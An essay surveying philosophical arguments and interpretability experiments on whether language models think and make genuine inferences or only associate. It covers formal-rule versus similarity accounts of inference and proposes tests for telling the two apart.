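A thinking model would therefore have to be both rational and not rational, which is impossible, so models don't think. The argument is valid, so only its premises are open to dispute. "Rational" here means that most of a thinker's inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or support the conclusion.

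Premise 1 allows for the ordinary mistakes people make, since it is about something that never responds correctly to its evidence. Stoljar and Zhang say it is better to conclude that such a thing isn't a thinker than that it is an extraordinarily irrational one.

Premise 2 depends on what a model's beliefs would be about. Stoljar and Zhang hold that these beliefs would be about patterns of tokens. The fact that "Paris" often follows "the capital of France is" is a fact about words, and doesn't by itself support the conclusion that Paris is the capital of France. If the model's conclusions are also about words, its inferences may be correct, but then it is thinking only about words.

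This premise is open to doubt. Most people also know that Paris is the capital of France only because they have read or heard it, though they have some idea of how writing comes to reflect facts, which a model might lack. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that there is quite strong evidence that models represent the world. The Dallas experiment is less decisive than it may seem, because what the researchers replaced inside Claude 3.5 Haiku could have represented either the state or the word "Texas".

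### Bad inferences

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) reject premise 1 in *How LLMs Might Think*. They argue that being irrational means making incorrect inferences. An incorrect inference is still an inference, and inferring is a kind of thinking, so an irrational model would be a thinker. Similarly, a maths teacher who marks a student's inference wrong still treats it as an inference.

They find support for this in all three accounts. A person can take a poor reason to be a good one. A mind could have a bad formal rule built in, such as inferring "p" from "if p then q" and "q". And the lioness might attack a giraffe after a storm has left the sand slightly too thin to trap it, and get kicked in the head.

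Stoljar and Zhang could accept most of this, because their argument is about something that never reasons correctly. A chess player can make one illegal move and still be playing chess, but not if every move is illegal. The best reply to them is the example of the built-in bad rule. A mind with no other rule would never have good support for its conclusions, yet it would be inferring every time by Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's definition. This is less clear on Boghossian's account, since it's hard to say what would show that someone takes premises to support a conclusion if they are always wrong about support. The dispute over premise 1 is therefore about what "inference" means, and no experiment on a model would settle it.

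### Evidence in the prompt

Gottlieb and colleagues think that models, if they think at all, probably only associate rather than infer. Such a model would be neither rational nor irrational, because it wouldn't move from one thought to the next in response to reasons, good or bad.

Their test, which builds on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's work, is to see what can change a step in thought. If you learn that bananas are really red and that the yellow ones you've seen were all part of a prank, you will stop inferring that the next banana is yellow. Associations don't respond to evidence like this. Someone who got sick after eating lutefisk, a fish dish, may still feel ill at the smell after learning that poison in the sauce was the cause. Associations weaken through extinction, in which one thing repeatedly appears without the other, as when a dog hears a bell many times and gets no food. They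 also weaken through counterconditioning, in which the thing is paired with something of the opposite value, such as a reward instead of a shock.

Gottlieb and colleagues then go through the ways of changing what a trained model does:

| Method | Example | How they classify it |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining | A model that always continues "sleep" with "furiously" reads a lot of text where other words follow | Extinction |
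| Fine-tuning on human ratings | Low scores stop a model from telling users that their question is stupid | Counterconditioning |
| Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is | Answers about where Paris is become more varied | Not aimed at any particular step, so not relevant |
| Chatting | A user writes that Baltimore is not in Texas | Not a rational intervention |

The last row is the difficult one, because a model often changes its answer when the prompt contains new evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of its planning problems even when the names in them were random. It can't have learned in training what those names went with, so it had to use the rules in the prompt. Gottlieb and colleagues accept that learning from a prompt doesn't look much like associative learning. For example, a model that reads that 1 gives 3, 2 gives 5 and 3 gives 7 can work out that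 4 gives 9.

Gottlieb and colleagues reply that a model's weights stay the same during a chat. Evidence changes someone's mind rationally only if it becomes a reason they act on, and nobody can act on a reason they don't believe. They argue that if a model has beliefs, these are stored in its weights, so a prompt can't give it a new one. They also consider a looser standard, under which a prompt could influence a model rationally by redirecting its attention. But on the theory of attention they use, attention is rational or irrational only when an inference controls it, so applying this standard requires already knowing whether models infer.

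The argument about weights isn't convincing. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count both passing judgements and lasting beliefs as thoughts. A network's activity could hold a passing judgement without any change to the weights. A person with severe amnesia, who can't form lasting memories, can still follow an argument and change their mind during a conversation.

The argument also depends on what "the model" means. Gottlieb and colleagues note that it could mean the trained network or one running copy of it, and they hope the choice doesn't matter. But new evidence from a user changes the thinker only if the thinker is the running copy, because the conversation is part of that copy's current state and nothing a user writes can change the trained network.

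Still, a changed answer is not enough to show that a model inferred something, because models also change their answers in response to nudges and misleading hints. A fair test would compare evidence that supports a conclusion with text that only mentions the same things. The experiment with flashed sentences does this, and researchers could run a version on models. They would give a model "if p then q" with "p" and measure the probability of "q", then give it the same sentence with "q" and measure the probability of "p". If the model only associates the two, both probabilities should rise.

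### Models as general reasoners

Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, takes a much more favourable view, arguing that language models succeed at inference across most of the subjects people reason about. He asked GPT-4 what would happen to a roll of toilet paper on a table with one short leg. It answered that the roll would move towards the lower side and might fall off, which takes some knowledge of tables, rolls and gravity. A system that had mastered only language could give fluent but useless answers, such as "Birds build nests in many states" when asked why different US states have different birds as mascots.

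Rothschild thinks models can do this because language leaves out so much. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits to store, while a poor-quality 15-second video of the theft takes about 12 million. A system that predicts text therefore has far fewer possibilities to handle than one that predicts video. A video generator trained without any language would refute his theory if it showed a good grasp of causes, numbers and what people and animals will do. He also wrote that models were weak at logic, mathematics and long arguments, but the proofs of 2026 have made that assessment out of date.

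Rothschild could agree with Stoljar and Zhang about every answer a model gives, even though their views seem to contradict each other. Rothschild says he is interested only in whether a system draws reasonable inferences "in the mechanical sense of spitting them out". He leaves aside whether it has beliefs and whether those beliefs are about the world.

### Reasoning as statistical inference

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, would call what models do "inference" rather than "reasoning", in the statistical sense of making a prediction from data. He describes a model as a Markov kernel, a function that takes the text so far and gives a probability for each possible next token. Its output follows logic to the extent that its training text does, with no guarantee beyond that.

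Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about explanations in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* Someone who comes home to a wet lawn may infer that it rained. A model may also suggest rain, but they argue that it does so from learned associations between words and can't check the explanation against the world unless other systems give it a way to do so.

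Højer's description is accurate, but it doesn't rule out formal rules. A theorem prover that printed its proofs one token at a time would also assign probabilities to the next token, one for the correct token and zero for the rest, so it would be a Markov kernel that follows logic perfectly. The description covers what a system computes, not how, which is the difference between Marr's top two levels. The lack of a guarantee doesn't separate models from people either, since people do better on the card task when the rule is about drinking beer.

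Højer's proposed measurements are more useful than the change of vocabulary. If $x$ is a set of premises and $y$ is the conclusion that follows by modus ponens, a model respects the rule to the extent that

$$\kappa(y \mid x) \ge 1-\delta$$

where $\kappa(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model continues $x$ with $y$, and $\delta$ is how far it may fall short of certainty. The probability should also stay nearly the same after changes that don't affect the logic, such as new names. Højer hasn't yet reported any results.

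These measurements could help decide between the accounts of inference. If a model applies a formal rule, $\delta$ should be small whatever the topic. If it judges by similarity, as Buckner's lions do, $\delta$ should grow as the content becomes less familiar. The planning results are a rough version of this test. Random names lowered GPT-5's performance much more than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, so Gemini behaves more like a system with formal rules, although a planning problem tests many abilities at once.

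### Symbols inside the network

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account also requires a thinker to have structured thoughts for formal rules to work on. Gottlieb and colleagues cite earlier evidence that transformers lack such thoughts. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, have since found good evidence of such structure.

If a network represented "cats chase dogs" by adding up one vector for each word, it would get the same total for "dogs chase cats". It can avoid this by combining each word with its role in the sentence before adding:

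$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big)+b$$

Here $f_i$ is the vector for a word, $r_i$ is the vector for its role (such as subject), and $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. $W$ and $b$ convert the total into the network's format.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the activity of several networks. They then replaced the activity with the formula's output and checked whether the network still gave the right answers. They tested GPT-OSS-20B this way on six tasks, including arithmetic, syllogisms and working out what a piece of code returns. With roles designed for each task, the model's accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points.

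They also edited parts of the structure. While the model was working on −2 + 3 × −4, they changed the 3 to an 8 inside the network, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they moved "polite" from the object to the subject, and the model responded as if the economists had been polite. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

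Gottlieb and colleagues pointed out that structured thoughts could still follow one another by association if the structure played no part in the step from one to the next. The edits show that the structure affects what GPT-OSS writes, but not that a formal rule connects the structure to the output. McCoy and colleagues studied what the representations are like and left for future work how the network produces them and what later layers do with them. Those layers might apply one general rule or many narrow ones, like the table of last digits that Claude uses for addition.

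The syllogisms come closest to formal inference, and GPT-OSS got only 76% of them right. The model could still have a built-in rule, because Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow for a mind that has a rule but often fails to apply it. This is reasonable for people, who get tired and distracted, but it makes it hard to show that a system lacks a rule.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that neural networks are only approximately symbolic. They mention that earlier networks often made mistakes when a word such as "hedgehog" was the object of a sentence if it had appeared in their training data only as a subject. A formal rule would treat "hedgehog" like any other noun.

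### What the model does and what a part of it does

When you look at a room, your visual system uses ambiguous images to estimate how far away things are. Many scientists call this inference, but we wouldn't normally say that you inferred the distance to the door. Gottlieb and colleagues use this example to warn against arguing that a model must make inferences because it can play chess or write code. An ability may depend on inference in some part of a system without the whole system inferring anything.

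The step from Dallas to Texas inside Claude 3.5 Haiku might be of this kind. Boghossian is interested in what a whole person does, so on his account the step wouldn't count as inference even if it followed a rule perfectly. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also exclude early vision, but their reason is that its rules aren't logical. They could count the step as inference if a formal rule produced it.

A step that a model writes down is a better candidate for an inference made by the whole model. Once the model has written that 20% of 30% is 6%, it can use the result, check it or reject it. In a system like Tree of Thoughts, where an outside program decides which steps to keep, the program and the model together make any inference that depends on this choice.

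A model may write "so" before a conclusion out of habit from its training text, without taking the premises to support the conclusion. One test is to add information that removes the support without denying the premise or the conclusion. Suppose a model has concluded from last night's rain that the streets are wet, and then reads that a roof covers the whole town. If it drew the conclusion because it took the rain to support it, it should now withdraw the conclusion but still accept that it rained. The test would need unfamiliar examples, because a model could just associate roofs with dry ground. If a model passed reliably, anyone who still denied that it infers would be arguing about the word, unless they could name another test they expect it to fail.
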